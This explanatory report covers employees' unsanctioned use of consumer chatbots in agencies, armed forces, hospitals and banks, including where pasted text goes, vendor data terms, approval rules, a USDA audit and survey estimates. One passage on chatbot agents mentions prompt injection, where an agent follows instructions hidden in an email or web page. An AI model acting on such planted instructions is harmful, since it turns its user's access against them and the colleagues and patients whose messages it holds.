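# Unsanctioned use of consumer chatbots in government, the military, hospitals and finance

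## What unsanctioned chatbot use is and where the text goes

A consumer chatbot is a general-purpose AI chat service that anyone can open with a free or personally paid account. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known; Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini work in much the same way. The user types or pastes text, and the service returns an answer, a summary, a draft or computer code. Staff in government agencies, armed forces, hospitals and banks have used these services in their daily work since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, often without asking anyone. Unsanctioned use means using an AI tool for work without the employer's approval. It is a particular concern for these institutions because they must control the text they hold about patients, suspects, soldiers and account holders, and pasting that text into a chatbot leaves a copy with a company that may have no obligations to them.

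The practice is often called "shadow AI", after "shadow IT", an older term for software and devices that employees use for work without telling the IT department, such as a private cloud-storage account for office files. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) defines shadow AI as the unsanctioned use of advanced AI "outside established organisational controls". The researchers, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, interviewed leaders at 27 operators of communications, energy and water infrastructure. Unlike a storage account, a chatbot also generates text, so the researchers consider both the risk that data leaves the organisation and the risk that unchecked machine-written material enters its documents.

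Because employees control their personal chatbot accounts, the employer has no contract covering what they type into them, no logs of it and no right to have it deleted.

### Four cases

The definition covers four situations, and a remedy for one may not help with another. In the clearest, an employee uses a tool that the employer has banned. All the Australian organisations had blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, after government advice, so anyone there who used it for work would have been breaking a stated rule.

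Employers have neither approved nor forbidden many other tools because nobody has reviewed where they store text or what their owners may do with it. Staff can use an unreviewed tool in good faith. Leaders in the CSIRO interviews often described employees who did not know which tools their organisation had sanctioned.

Unsanctioned use is easiest to miss when the employer already pays the same vendor. A ministry may buy ChatGPT Enterprise for its staff while one official keeps signing in to ChatGPT with a private email address. The two products have almost the same name and screen and may run the same model, but the private account falls under consumer terms, not the terms the ministry negotiated.

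Staff also use approved tools for purposes the employer has ruled out or never considered. One Australian leader described staff using "approved technology with data they have approved access to" in ways nobody had assessed. The employer still has its contract and logs, but it has not judged the use itself, for instance when a clerk asks a tool cleared for drafting letters to rank job applicants. Vendors add to the problem by switching on AI features in software the employer bought for other reasons, which several leaders complained about.

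Incidents can be hard to classify as sanctioned or unsanctioned. Madhu Gottumukkala, interim head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT while his department was blocking the tool for other employees. The agency's spokeswoman said he had permission to use it with controls in place, according to ITPro's *CISA’s interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT*.

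### The path of one pasted paragraph

If a hospital clerk pastes a paragraph from a discharge letter into a free ChatGPT account and asks for plainer wording, the browser encrypts the paragraph and sends it to OpenAI's servers. Encryption keeps eavesdroppers on the network from reading the text but doesn't limit what OpenAI can do with it. Monitoring software on a hospital computer may record the visit or detect the paste, but the hospital can't see either if the clerk uses their own phone.

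The model turns the paragraph into a reply, and OpenAI stores both. OpenAI tells consumers that it keeps content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the US and elsewhere. The exchange stays in the clerk's chat history until the clerk deletes it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, an uploaded file saved to the account's library stays there even when the user deletes the chat. ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries details into later conversations, may also keep something from the letter.

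OpenAI's staff or outside providers can open a chat for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models if the user has not opted out. A leak in September 2026 gave some idea of how much they read to improve models. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media and based on internal documents and real prompts, reported that humans were reading ChatGPT users' messages and that some contained sensitive personal information. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) gave the scale in its headline. OpenAI anonymises the chats first but acknowledges that some sensitive information may remain visible, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). This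 is weak protection for work text, because removing a clerk's name from the record leaves a patient's name in the text unless a filter catches it.

Companies other than OpenAI also have people review chatbot conversations. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta contractors reviewed real conversations with the company's chatbot. Google asks users in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see.

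Training is a separate step from reading. The developer adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, so that its output better fits a body of text, which can include consumer chats. OpenAI may train on these chats unless the user opts out, and takes steps to reduce the personal information in the training data, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Even after opting out, a user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply may release the whole conversation for training.

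If a user deletes a ChatGPT chat, it disappears from the screen at once and OpenAI schedules it for erasure within 30 days, unless the company has already de-identified it and separated it from the account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. Deleting a chat also doesn't remove its text from models already trained on it. Anthropic tells its own users in *How long do you store my data?* that their data will remain in models it has already trained.

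### Consumer and business terms

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each sell accounts to individuals and to organisations, and they treat the text differently. Their published terms, as they stood in late 2026, come down to this:

| Account | Training on chats | How long chats stay |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Claude Free, Pro, Max | Yes, if the model-improvement setting is on | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; de-identified copies up to 5 years if the setting is on |
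| Gemini, personal | Yes, while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | 18 months by default; chats that reviewers have seen, up to 3 years; 72 hours with the setting off |
| ChatGPT Business and Enterprise | Not by default | Indefinitely by default; Enterprise customers can set a limit |
| Claude for Work | Not by default | Until someone deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Gemini app, business account | Not without the customer's permission | 18 months by default; administrators can choose 3 or 36 |

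OpenAI, in *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, and Anthropic, in the commercial version of *Is my data used for model training?*, both commit not to train on business customers' data by default. Google extends its promise to business customers to cover human review. Consumer defaults are less clear. When Anthropic introduced training on consumer chats, its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) described the change as a choice for users, while Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, described it as training by default unless the user opts out.

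Business accounts can keep chats for longer than personal ones. Google keeps a personal Gemini user's chats for 72 hours when activity is turned off, while ChatGPT Business keeps them indefinitely, according to OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance*. But a business account gives the employer control over the chats. Anthropic treats the commercial customer as the "controller" of the data, the legal term for the party that decides how others may use it, and the customer can read and export what its staff typed. Google gives administrators audit logs. When an employee leaves, OpenAI keeps the chats in the employer's workspace, whereas the history in a personal account stays with the employee.

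Employees can keep their text out of training at all three companies by turning off the training setting or using a temporary chat, with exceptions for feedback and safety review. But their employer cannot check that they did so, and Google may still use human reviewers for safety when the setting is off. Some protections come only with particular products. For example, US health-privacy law requires a contract that OpenAI offers for ChatGPT for Healthcare and its programming interface, but not for personal accounts.

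Business terms also have exceptions. Clicking the feedback button can send a Claude for Work conversation into training unless the organisation's owner disables the button. Some customers had negotiated "zero data retention", under which Anthropic stored nothing after answering. Since June 2026 they have had to accept 30 days' storage to use its most capable class of models. Anthropic says in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that it needs this storage to detect misuse spread over many requests.

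These are the companies' own promises, and outsiders seldom see how they work in practice. The Project Lily leak, a rare exception, revealed a process broadly consistent with OpenAI's terms, though a reader told of "a limited number of authorized OpenAI personnel" and trusted service providers might not have expected hundreds of contractors.

### How the text could reach an outsider

The most ordinary way for this text to leak is through a stolen account. Anyone with the password can read the saved chats, which may contain months of work text. Security firms have repeatedly found ChatGPT logins in data stolen by malware. The thefts are well documented, but it is usually unknown which work documents the thieves read, if any. An organisation with a business plan can require a second login step for everyone on it, but it cannot set any requirements for personal accounts.

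Shared links can also expose text. Chatbots let users publish a conversation at a web address, and in 2025 search engines indexed ChatGPT conversations that people had shared this way. Google warns that anyone with the public link to an app made in Canvas, Gemini's tool for building small apps, can view and edit the app's saved data.

Courts can override a chatbot company's promise to delete text. A US federal order in 2025 made OpenAI keep deleted and temporary chats from certain accounts for roughly five months, according to WitnessAI, a company that sells AI monitoring to employers. Because an order to preserve chats doesn't require the company to hand them over, this is better evidence that deleted text can persist than of who ends up reading it.

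Faults or breaches at the provider can expose chat data. In March 2023, for example, OpenAI disclosed that a software bug had shown some users the titles of other people's chats. The Project Lily reporting, which drew on real prompts that had reached a journalist, points to another path. Anyone given access to chats for review can leak them.

Press coverage often focuses on another danger, that a chatbot will reveal an uploaded document in its answers to other people. After the Gottumukkala upload, TechRepublic wrote that such text "may be used to help improve responses for other users" and reported concern about how quickly it might spread (*Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*). An expert at the security company Mimecast told ITPro that there is often no clear way to know where the data "may surface next", but he gave no example of it resurfacing.

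Several things must happen before pasted text reaches another user through a model. The user's settings must allow training, and the developer must select that chat. OpenAI used a subset of conversations to refine its models, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, and told the commissioner that for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 it had cut the link to user accounts and run a filter to remove certain kinds of identifying information. A confidential contract clause with no names in it would probably pass such a filter, which targets only identifying information. The model must then retain the wording. Researchers have extracted verbatim training text from language models, including ChatGPT, but models retain passages that recur many times far more readily than a paragraph pasted once. Finally, another user must draw the passage out and recognise it as genuine, even though chatbots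 also make up plausible text.

Training cannot expose pasted text to other users the same day, because a model's weights do not change while people chat with it. The text could only appear in a later model's answers. There is better evidence that chatbots disclose personal details in general. Hoodline (2026) cites an MIT Technology Review investigation that collected cases of chatbots giving out real people's phone numbers and home addresses. But developers also train on public web pages, which contain such details, so these cases cannot show that anything came from another user's chat. Work documents could resurface this way, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for exposure through stolen logins, shared links or human review.

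### When the chatbot has access to email and files

The hospital clerk chose one paragraph to share. With an agent, a chatbot that carries out tasks in other programs, the user no longer makes that choice. By late 2026 ordinary subscribers could connect one to their own email and files. According to Google's terms for Gemini Spark, a trial feature of this kind, Spark can work through a browser on Google's machines, which stores the cookies that keep the user logged in to websites. On a Mac, it can also edit files in folders the user has connected. To finish a task, it passes information to other services, possibly including sensitive material from the connected apps. Google warns that Gemini can make mistakes such as "sharing your data with third parties unexpectedly", and tells users to supervise it closely.

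An employee who links a mailbox containing work messages to a chatbot agent gives the agent access to all of them, including those from colleagues and patients who don't know about it. The agent acts under the employee's login, so the employer's records probably won't distinguish its actions from the employee's. It may also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or web page, which is known as prompt injection.

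Privacy settings give less help here. Spark runs only with Keep Activity on, the same setting that lets Google train on chats and send some to reviewers, so a user who wants the agent has to give up the main consumer safeguard. According to the consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company excludes raw content from linked services such as Google Drive from training, unless someone copies it into the chat, but includes data collected through Claude for Chrome, which works inside the browser. OpenAI notes that unlinking an app stops future access but leaves the conversations that used its data in place.

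It is unclear how far unsanctioned agents have spread in workplaces. The leaders whom Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed reported none, and one described the use they saw as "just chat". But the interviews ended in April 2026 and recorded only what senior staff had noticed, which may be very little when an agent runs on a private account.

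## What makes a tool approved in an agency, an armed force, a hospital and a bank

Even with a business account, a chatbot is not an approved tool until someone inside the institution decides that staff may enter its information into the chatbot. In government and the armed forces, that decision depends mostly on the system's security. In hospitals it depends on patient data and medical use, and in banks on records and supervision.

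### Government agencies

Software needs an authorization to operate before it can run on a US government network. NIST, the US standards agency, defines this in its glossary entry *security authorization (to operate)* as a senior official's decision to let a system run and explicitly accept the risk to the agency, to individuals and to the country. The official relies on an agreed set of security and privacy controls, including controls on who can log in, how the system encrypts data and what it logs. Assessors test the controls, the official can ask for changes, and the agency keeps monitoring the system afterwards. Authorization does not require anyone to check whether a chatbot's answers are true.

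Hundreds of agencies might each have to examine a chatbot vendor's servers without FedRAMP, the government's security review programme for cloud services. It does much of that work once and shares the evidence. Agencies can also issue their own approvals, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*. In August 2025 FedRAMP (2025) began giving priority to chatbots for federal workers if the vendor offered single sign-on, role-based access and a guarantee to keep customer data separate. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first chatbot prioritized. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and its programming interface had passed at the Moderate level, the middle of three, though each agency still makes its own decision. The authorization does not cover personal ChatGPT accounts.

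Whether a use is approved depends as much on the information entered as on the tool. Controlled unclassified information is government information that is not secret but that rules require staff to protect, such as police case files or details of critical infrastructure. *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (2026), from the Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives office that oversees these rules, prohibits agency staff from entering such information, or anything classified, into AI systems that have an internet connection, connect to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or connect to environments that don't meet the required standards. Read literally, this would rule out almost any cloud service, including ones that agencies have authorised for this material. The office probably meant systems without accreditation, since it also tells agencies to assess each system with their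 security and information officers. Both readings rule out using a personal chatbot account for this information.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets policy on top of these security rules. Its current memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), pushes agencies to adopt AI faster and to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements". Agencies had 270 days, until 29 December 2025, to bring their policies on IT, data, cybersecurity and privacy into line. The same deadline applied to a policy on acceptable use of generative AI, but OMB wrote that agencies "should" have one, while it used "must" for the other policies.

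M-25-21 did not loosen the authorisation rules. According to a footnote, accepting the risk of a particular AI use does not replace authorising the system. An agency therefore has to decide separately on the chatbot and on what staff do with it. The second decision is most demanding for "high-impact" AI, where the output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect somebody's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a use and write an impact assessment before it starts. Using an authorised chatbot to draft a newsletter would not trigger these requirements, but using it to rank applicants for housing aid probably would.

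Agencies set different limits on how ordinary staff may use AI tools. The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lets staff enter only the kinds of data that each tool is approved for. Anyone who wants to use an approved tool for a new high-impact purpose needs new approval from the chief AI officer.

The Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2026), signed seven weeks later, is more permissive. Interior staff may use personal chatbot accounts, free or paid, for work if the data is not sensitive and no other rule forbids it. Pasting a published press release into free ChatGPT is therefore allowed. Sensitive data includes personal details, procurement papers, drafts that precede a decision, and controlled unclassified information. Authorization can also differ between modes of the same tool. A "work" mode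 that reads an employee's files can be authorized for sensitive data, while a "web" mode that sends prompts to search the internet is not.

Federal law also requires agencies to keep records of their business. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) explains how this applies to chatbots. Under the guidance, using a chatbot does not in itself create a federal record. Prompts and outputs probably become records when an agency saves them in its own systems and uses them for official business, but text that stays on ChatGPT's servers is not necessarily a record. If an official copies a summary from a personal account into a briefing, the briefing may well be a record, while the prompt stays in the private account, where the agency cannot retrieve it.

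### Armed forces

The US armed forces use the same authorization process and also rate cloud services by Impact Level. Levels 2, 4 and 5 cover unclassified services, and Level 6 covers Secret ones (US Army, 2025). Level 2 is for information with no controls on it, while controlled unclassified information needs Level 4 or 5. The Pentagon's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with a Level 5 version of Gemini (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). CDO Magazine reported that GenAI.mil users still may not enter protected health information or personally identifiable information.

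Secret and Top Secret material sits on separate networks with no connection to the public internet, and a tool needs its own authorization for each. A few commercial products have one. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists Ask Sage, a platform that gives military users access to language models, as authorized for controlled, Secret and Top Secret information. No consumer chatbot has such an authorization, and moving classified text to a device that can reach one would itself break the rules on classified information. Outsiders also see less of what the military has approved, because M-25-21 does not cover AI inside national security systems and exempts the Defense Department from publishing an inventory.

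Approval in one service does not carry over to another. The Air Force built a chatbot called NIPRGPT for unclassified work, and the Army banned it from Army networks. The Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, accepted it. Murray (2025) announced in *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools* that members could no longer use commercial tools such as ChatGPT for work and had to cancel any subscriptions, but could use NIPRGPT, the Army's CamoGPT or their own department's DHSChat. According to the US Coast Guard's *Guide to USCG-Authorized Generative AI Tools*, all three can take controlled unclassified information, with some limits, but only DHSChat is cleared for personal details and law-enforcement material. A member who sorts a list of names in NIPRGPT or CamoGPT could therefore break the rules.

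The US Army has also been stricter about records than the National Archives was a year later. Its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) orders the owners of AI systems to capture prompts, outputs and revisions, retain them as official records, and be able to retrieve them for freedom-of-information requests. The order can only work on systems that have an owner inside the Army, which a soldier's personal account does not.

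### Hospitals

Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a US hospital may give identifiable patient information to a vendor that works for it only after the vendor signs a business associate agreement. The vendor promises to use the information only for permitted purposes, protect it, report breaches, and return or destroy it when the contract ends, where feasible. No government office certifies chatbots as HIPAA-compliant. The hospital has to analyse the risks itself, and a signed agreement does not make a carelessly set up tool compliant.

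OpenAI does not offer this contract for personal accounts, so pasting an identifiable discharge letter into one is an unlawful disclosure, even if nobody at OpenAI reads it. A clerk could lawfully paste a letter that no longer identifies the patient, but deleting the name is not enough. Under the standard method the clerk must remove 18 kinds of identifier, including record numbers, most places smaller than a state, and dates more exact than the year, which appear throughout discharge letters.

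In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) classes health data as a special category, which organisations may process only on listed grounds, including medical care. A hospital that uses a vendor to process this data needs a contract binding the vendor to the hospital's instructions. The hospital must usually assess the risks before processing health data on a large scale, and meet further conditions before the data leaves Europe. A doctor who enters patient data into a personal chatbot account passes it to an organisation that does not act for the hospital.

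Medical device law adds a separate test. The EU Medical Device Regulation covers software intended for diagnosis, prediction, monitoring or treatment, and the maker must put such software through a conformity assessment before anyone uses it on patients. In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026) write that ChatGPT and similar general tools have not gone through this assessment. They conclude that doctors have no legal basis for using these tools for clinical reasoning, whatever their hospital's position.

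That may go further than the regulation. Its definition of a device depends on what the manufacturer intends, and most of its duties fall on manufacturers, so it is less clear that a doctor personally breaks it by asking ChatGPT a clinical question. However, no assessor has checked ChatGPT for that purpose, and a hospital could not present it as a certified device. Petersson and colleagues accept that administrative use is legal under device law.

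With a proper data-protection contract, hospital staff could put patient letters into a business chatbot for rewording, but the chatbot would still not be cleared as a medical device to suggest a diagnosis. A doctor who asks free ChatGPT about a rare disease without mentioning any patient raises no data-protection issue, but does raise the question of whether the chatbot is being used as a medical device.

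The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which supplies its own chatbots to staff, must follow both HIPAA, which covers its hospitals, and the rules for federal agencies.

### Banks and brokers

Each bank decides which tools its staff may use and must be able to show that it still meets duties that long predate chatbots. Banks have no equivalent of the authorization to operate, and no financial regulator licenses chatbots for them.

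Record-keeping is the most awkward duty for US brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires them to keep the business communications they send and receive for at least three years. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, also requires firms to supervise their staff, including by reviewing their correspondence. In 2024 it reminded members that these rules apply to generative AI as to any other technology. Regulators have already fined firms for failing to keep business messages that staff sent on personal phones, and using a personal chatbot account leaves a similar gap in the records.

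It is unclear, though, whether a prompt counts as a "communication" under the rule, which was written when firms used letters and memos. A firm could argue that typing a question into a chatbot is more like running a web search, but a summary that the broker then sends to a client is plainly a communication. With an approved tool, the firm can store both prompts and answers, so it does not need to settle the question. If the broker used a personal account and a regulator decided that prompts were communications, the firm could not retrieve them.

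US brokers and banks must also have written safeguards for customer information and oversee the vendors that handle it. Under federal guidelines, banks should require those vendors by contract to protect the information. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology providers. An employee's free chatbot account will not appear in the register because the firm has no contract for it.

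### The same request in four jobs

Suppose a caseworker, a staff officer, a doctor and a broker each paste a three-page document into a free ChatGPT account and ask for a half-page summary.

A caseworker who supervises people on probation in Washington, DC, may handle a client's file with an address and drug-test results. CSOSA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), the policy of the federal agency that does this work, bars staff from entering personal or controlled information into any AI tool unless the IT office has authorised a specific business purpose. The Information Security Oversight Office's ban very probably applies too, since such a file is likely to count as controlled unclassified information. A state caseworker would answer to state rules. The State of Oregon's *Updated Interim Generative AI Access and Usage Guidance* (2025), for instance, limits Microsoft Copilot and similar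 tools to the two least sensitive levels of data, "Published" and "Limited", so an Oregon caseworker could not put a client's file into Copilot either.

The staff officer's document lists which vehicles in a brigade are out of service, and it carries a controlled marking. It names nobody, so privacy law doesn't apply, but the officer still breaks the ban on putting controlled information into an unaccredited system. The officer could put the document into GenAI.mil unless the annex describes soldiers' injuries. If any paragraph is Secret, the document may not go into any unclassified tool.

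A doctor who pastes a discharge letter into a consumer chatbot discloses patient information without the contract that US law requires. In Sweden, this breaches the GDPR for much the same reason. Medical device law doesn't apply if the doctor only asks for a shorter version, because that is administrative work, but it would apply if the doctor then asked what the diagnosis might be.

The broker's document is a series of emails from a client about selling a portfolio. Pasting them into a consumer chatbot sends customer information to a vendor the firm has never vetted, and the broker's supervisor cannot review the exchange. If the broker emails the chatbot's summary to the client from a work address, the firm will have a copy of the message, but nothing in it will show that a chatbot wrote the summary. If the document were a company's published annual report, pasting it in would not expose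 customer information, but the lack of supervision would still be a problem if the broker used the answer to advise someone.

Deleting names before pasting would help some of these four people more than others. It could make the doctor's request lawful if the doctor removed every other identifier too. It might reduce the harm in the caseworker's and the broker's cases, but each would still be a breach. It would not help the staff officer, whose document is sensitive because of its information about vehicles.

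### When the approval itself is missing

These rules assume that institutions carry out their own approval steps, but the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) often did not. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, published by the department's Office of Inspector General on 12 May 2026, found that 73 of the 82 AI uses listed as operational in the department's 2024 inventory (89%) had gone live without an authorization to operate. Two of the other nine lacked required documents, leaving seven that were properly approved.

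The inspectors blamed the department for putting the rollout of AI ahead of security and governance. New rules don't explain the gap, because the department's own regulation has required this authorization since 2014 and the inventory predates memorandum M-25-21.

The inspectors could not confirm that USDA's count of 82 AI uses was right. The department compiles its inventory once a year by asking the people responsible for AI uses to report them, and nobody checks the answers. An annual count also goes out of date quickly. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), from the congressional audit office GAO, reports that AI uses across 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. The inspectors also picked eight USDA uses that looked high-impact and asked for the reviews that should have determined whether they were. The department had not performed or documented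 those reviews as required.

The department's record on M-25-21 was better where the task was to appoint someone or publish a plan:

| Deadline | What M-25-21 asked for | USDA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2025 | A chief AI officer | Met |
| 30 September 2025 | A compliance plan and a public AI strategy | Met |
| Every year | A published inventory of AI uses | Met |
| 29 December 2025 | Updated policies on IT, data, cybersecurity and privacy | Not met |
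| 29 December 2025 | A generative AI policy | Not met |
| 3 April 2026 | Minimum safeguards for high-impact AI | Not met |

USDA officials told the inspectors that they had not updated or developed any AI policies or procedures. The inspectors counted the generative AI policy as a requirement, although the budget office had said only that agencies "should" write one. In early 2026, USDA employees had no department-wide generative AI policy to check for whether ChatGPT was allowed.

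The 82 uses involved many kinds of AI, not only chatbots, and a system without an authorization may still be secure. The inspectors warned of possible data breaches but did not report any. They did find that a tool could appear on the department's official list without any senior official having accepted its risks, so staff could not treat the list as proof of approval.

The department's technology office agreed with all four recommendations and set deadlines through 2026. By 30 June it was to have a checklist for every IT purchase, recording whether the product uses AI and whether it is in the inventory. A new process for authorising AI before it enters the network was due by 31 December. The checklist should catch AI features in purchased software, but it would not catch an employee's use of a free chatbot account, because that involves no purchase.

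## How many staff do it, and how that is measured

Inspectors at the US Department of Agriculture began their audit with the department's own list of AI systems, so they could not have found employees using free ChatGPT accounts. Most estimates of how many employees do this come from surveys in which staff report their own behaviour. Estimates of unsanctioned use range from about a quarter to two-thirds of staff, both because workplaces differ and because pollsters have asked different questions of different kinds of people.

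### Surveys, usage logs and audits

Only a survey can measure how much staff use chatbots for work on their private phones, because the employer has no record of it. A survey can also establish whether staff knew they were breaking a rule. But the answers depend on respondents' honesty and on their knowledge of the rules, which is often poor. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) found that 19% of employees did not know whether their organisation had a policy on generative AI. These employees cannot reliably say whether a tool is approved.

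The researchers kept that survey anonymous but still suspect it understates misuse, because people like to present themselves well. Recruitment may bias the results the other way. Pollsters find many respondents online, and people who fill in web questionnaires are more likely to have tried a chatbot than people who don't. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

Usage logs show which sites and tools staff devices reached. When an office laptop opens ChatGPT, network equipment typically records the device, the time, the web address and the amount of data sent and received. Logs don't rely on anyone's memory and cover every device on the network, so they work well for tracking changes from month to month.

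Network logs can still overcount or undercount unsanctioned use. An employee who plans a holiday with ChatGPT at lunch leaves much the same trace as one who summarises a case file, because the employer cannot read the encrypted text without extra inspection software. A simple log may also fail to distinguish a personal account from a company account with the same vendor. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues point out that staff also reach AI through features built into approved platforms. That traffic looks like ordinary use of approved software.

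Private devices leave the largest gap in measurement. Half the respondents in PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) had used AI for work tasks on a personal device. Software that searches the computer, such as the detector for unsanctioned AI agents in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), can find programs that do not appear in network logs, but only on machines where the employer can install it.

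In an audit, inspectors choose some systems or offices, read the paperwork, interview staff and test what they find. Audits give the best evidence of whether a use was approved, because inspectors check whether an authorization exists instead of asking whether staff believe it does. But audits are slow and tend to start from what the institution already knows about. Investigators looking into a single incident can establish exactly what one person typed, but they learn little about how many colleagues do the same.

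*Detecting Shadow AI* reports that only 37% of organisations in IBM's 2025 study of data breaches had policies to manage AI or detect its unsanctioned use.

### What the percentages count

News stories often merge three measurements: how many staff use AI for work, how many use a tool their employer has not approved, and how many enter sensitive data into such a tool. A doctor who dictates notes into the hospital's own transcription tool belongs only in the first count. One who puts a general medical question to free ChatGPT without the hospital's approval belongs in the first two.

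The group a percentage is taken from matters as much. In 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn surveyed 31,000 people and found that 75% of knowledge workers used generative AI at work. The study's better-known figure, as summarized in *Detecting Shadow AI*, is that 78% of AI users brought their own tools. Since only 75% used AI, that is about 59% of all the knowledge workers. Bringing a tool does not always break a rule, since some employers, such as the US Department of the Interior, allow it within limits. Microsoft also had an interest in the result, because it sells employers the approved alternative.

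### The Melbourne and KPMG study

The largest survey is by Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, and many articles on the subject cite it. They ran it online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Of the 48,340 participants, 32,352 were employees. KPMG, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI governance, partly funded the survey, but the researchers say they worked independently.

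The researchers asked "At your work, how often have you…" about a series of acts, with answers from "never" to "very often". They counted everyone who did not answer "never", so the 44% who admitted using AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines include 13% who said "rarely". The other 31% did it at least sometimes. The 61% who had avoided revealing that they used AI and the 48% who had uploaded company information to a public AI tool also include people who had done so rarely. Hiding AI use need not involve breaking a rule, since an employee may keep quiet about an approved tool to avoid looking lazy.

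These percentages cover only employees who use AI, and the survey found that 27% of employees never use it at work. If the percentages are based on the other 73%, about 32% of all employees had broken a policy with AI, and about 35% had uploaded company information. KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025) gives the policy-breaking figure as 44% "of employees", which overstates it by roughly twelve points.

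In emerging economies such as India and Nigeria, 72% of employees used AI at least every few months, compared with 49% in advanced economies, so the global figures probably overstate use in a British ministry or an American hospital. They could instead understate it, because the data are nearly two years old and AI use has grown since.

In the same study, 67% of AI users whose organisation had banned generative AI had done things like uploading company information to public tools, compared with 33% where there was no policy. The researchers suggest that outright bans may be ineffective, but these figures leave out employees who gave up AI because of a ban. If a ban persuaded 90 of 100 employees to give up AI and the other 10 carried on with ChatGPT, the survey would record a rate of 100%, because all the remaining AI users would be breaking the policy. Organisations may also be more likely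 to ban AI after they have caught staff misusing it.

### Government professionals

*Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports that 27% of government professionals use AI tools that their organisation has not sanctioned, compared with 34% of professionals in all sectors. Butler works for the research institute of Thomson Reuters, which published the figures and sells research software to lawyers, accountants and governments.

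The figures come from an annual survey that Thomson Reuters ran in March and April 2026. LegalTech Monitor's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026) gives the sample as 1,816 people in 62 countries, working in law, tax, audit, accounting, compliance, risk and global trade. The government respondents are therefore mostly lawyers, auditors and tax specialists in public bodies, who may behave quite differently from caseworkers or police officers, and they work under many different national rules.

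Butler's article gives neither the wording of the question nor the number of government respondents. If there were 200, sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 21% to 33%, and the top of that range is close to the average for all professionals. A lower rate in government is plausible, since Gillespie and colleagues found less AI use of any kind there than in other sectors. But the 27% means only that the rate is probably around a quarter among government professionals of this kind, and it does not show how many of them entered sensitive data.

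### A count of companies

A much higher figure comes from Project NANDA, a research initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It found that employees in over 90% of companies regularly use personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies have bought official subscriptions (Lichtenberg, 2025, *The ‘shadow AI economy’ is booming*).

Both numbers are for companies, so the 90% figure is compatible with almost any share of workers using personal accounts. A bank with 10,000 staff could be included in the 90% if thirty of them used personal accounts regularly, and it would count the same as a bank where 9,000 did.

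The sample is also weak. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) describes its findings as preliminary. It draws on interviews with representatives of 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences between January and June 2025. People who go to industry conferences are not typical of employers, and senior leaders are badly placed to describe something that employees do without telling them. Published accounts of the sample also differ. Fortune (2025) reported 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees, and a day later Lichtenberg gave the smaller numbers in the same magazine. The study supports little more than the claim that personal accounts are used in most companies, which few people would dispute.

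### Why the vendor polls disagree

Two surveys and a news article published in 2026 put unsanctioned use at between about half and two-thirds of workers. BlackFog (2026) found 49% in a Sapio Research survey of 2,000 employees in November 2025. In *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever*, published on the technology site TechRadar in October, Hale (2026) reported that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. PagerDuty found 66% in a Wakefield Research survey of 1,250 office staff in April 2026.

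Of the two companies behind the polls, BlackFog sells products that stop data leaving a company, as IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) notes, and PagerDuty sells software for handling IT failures. A company is more likely to pay for and promote a poll that makes its customers' problem look large, though this doesn't make the numbers false.

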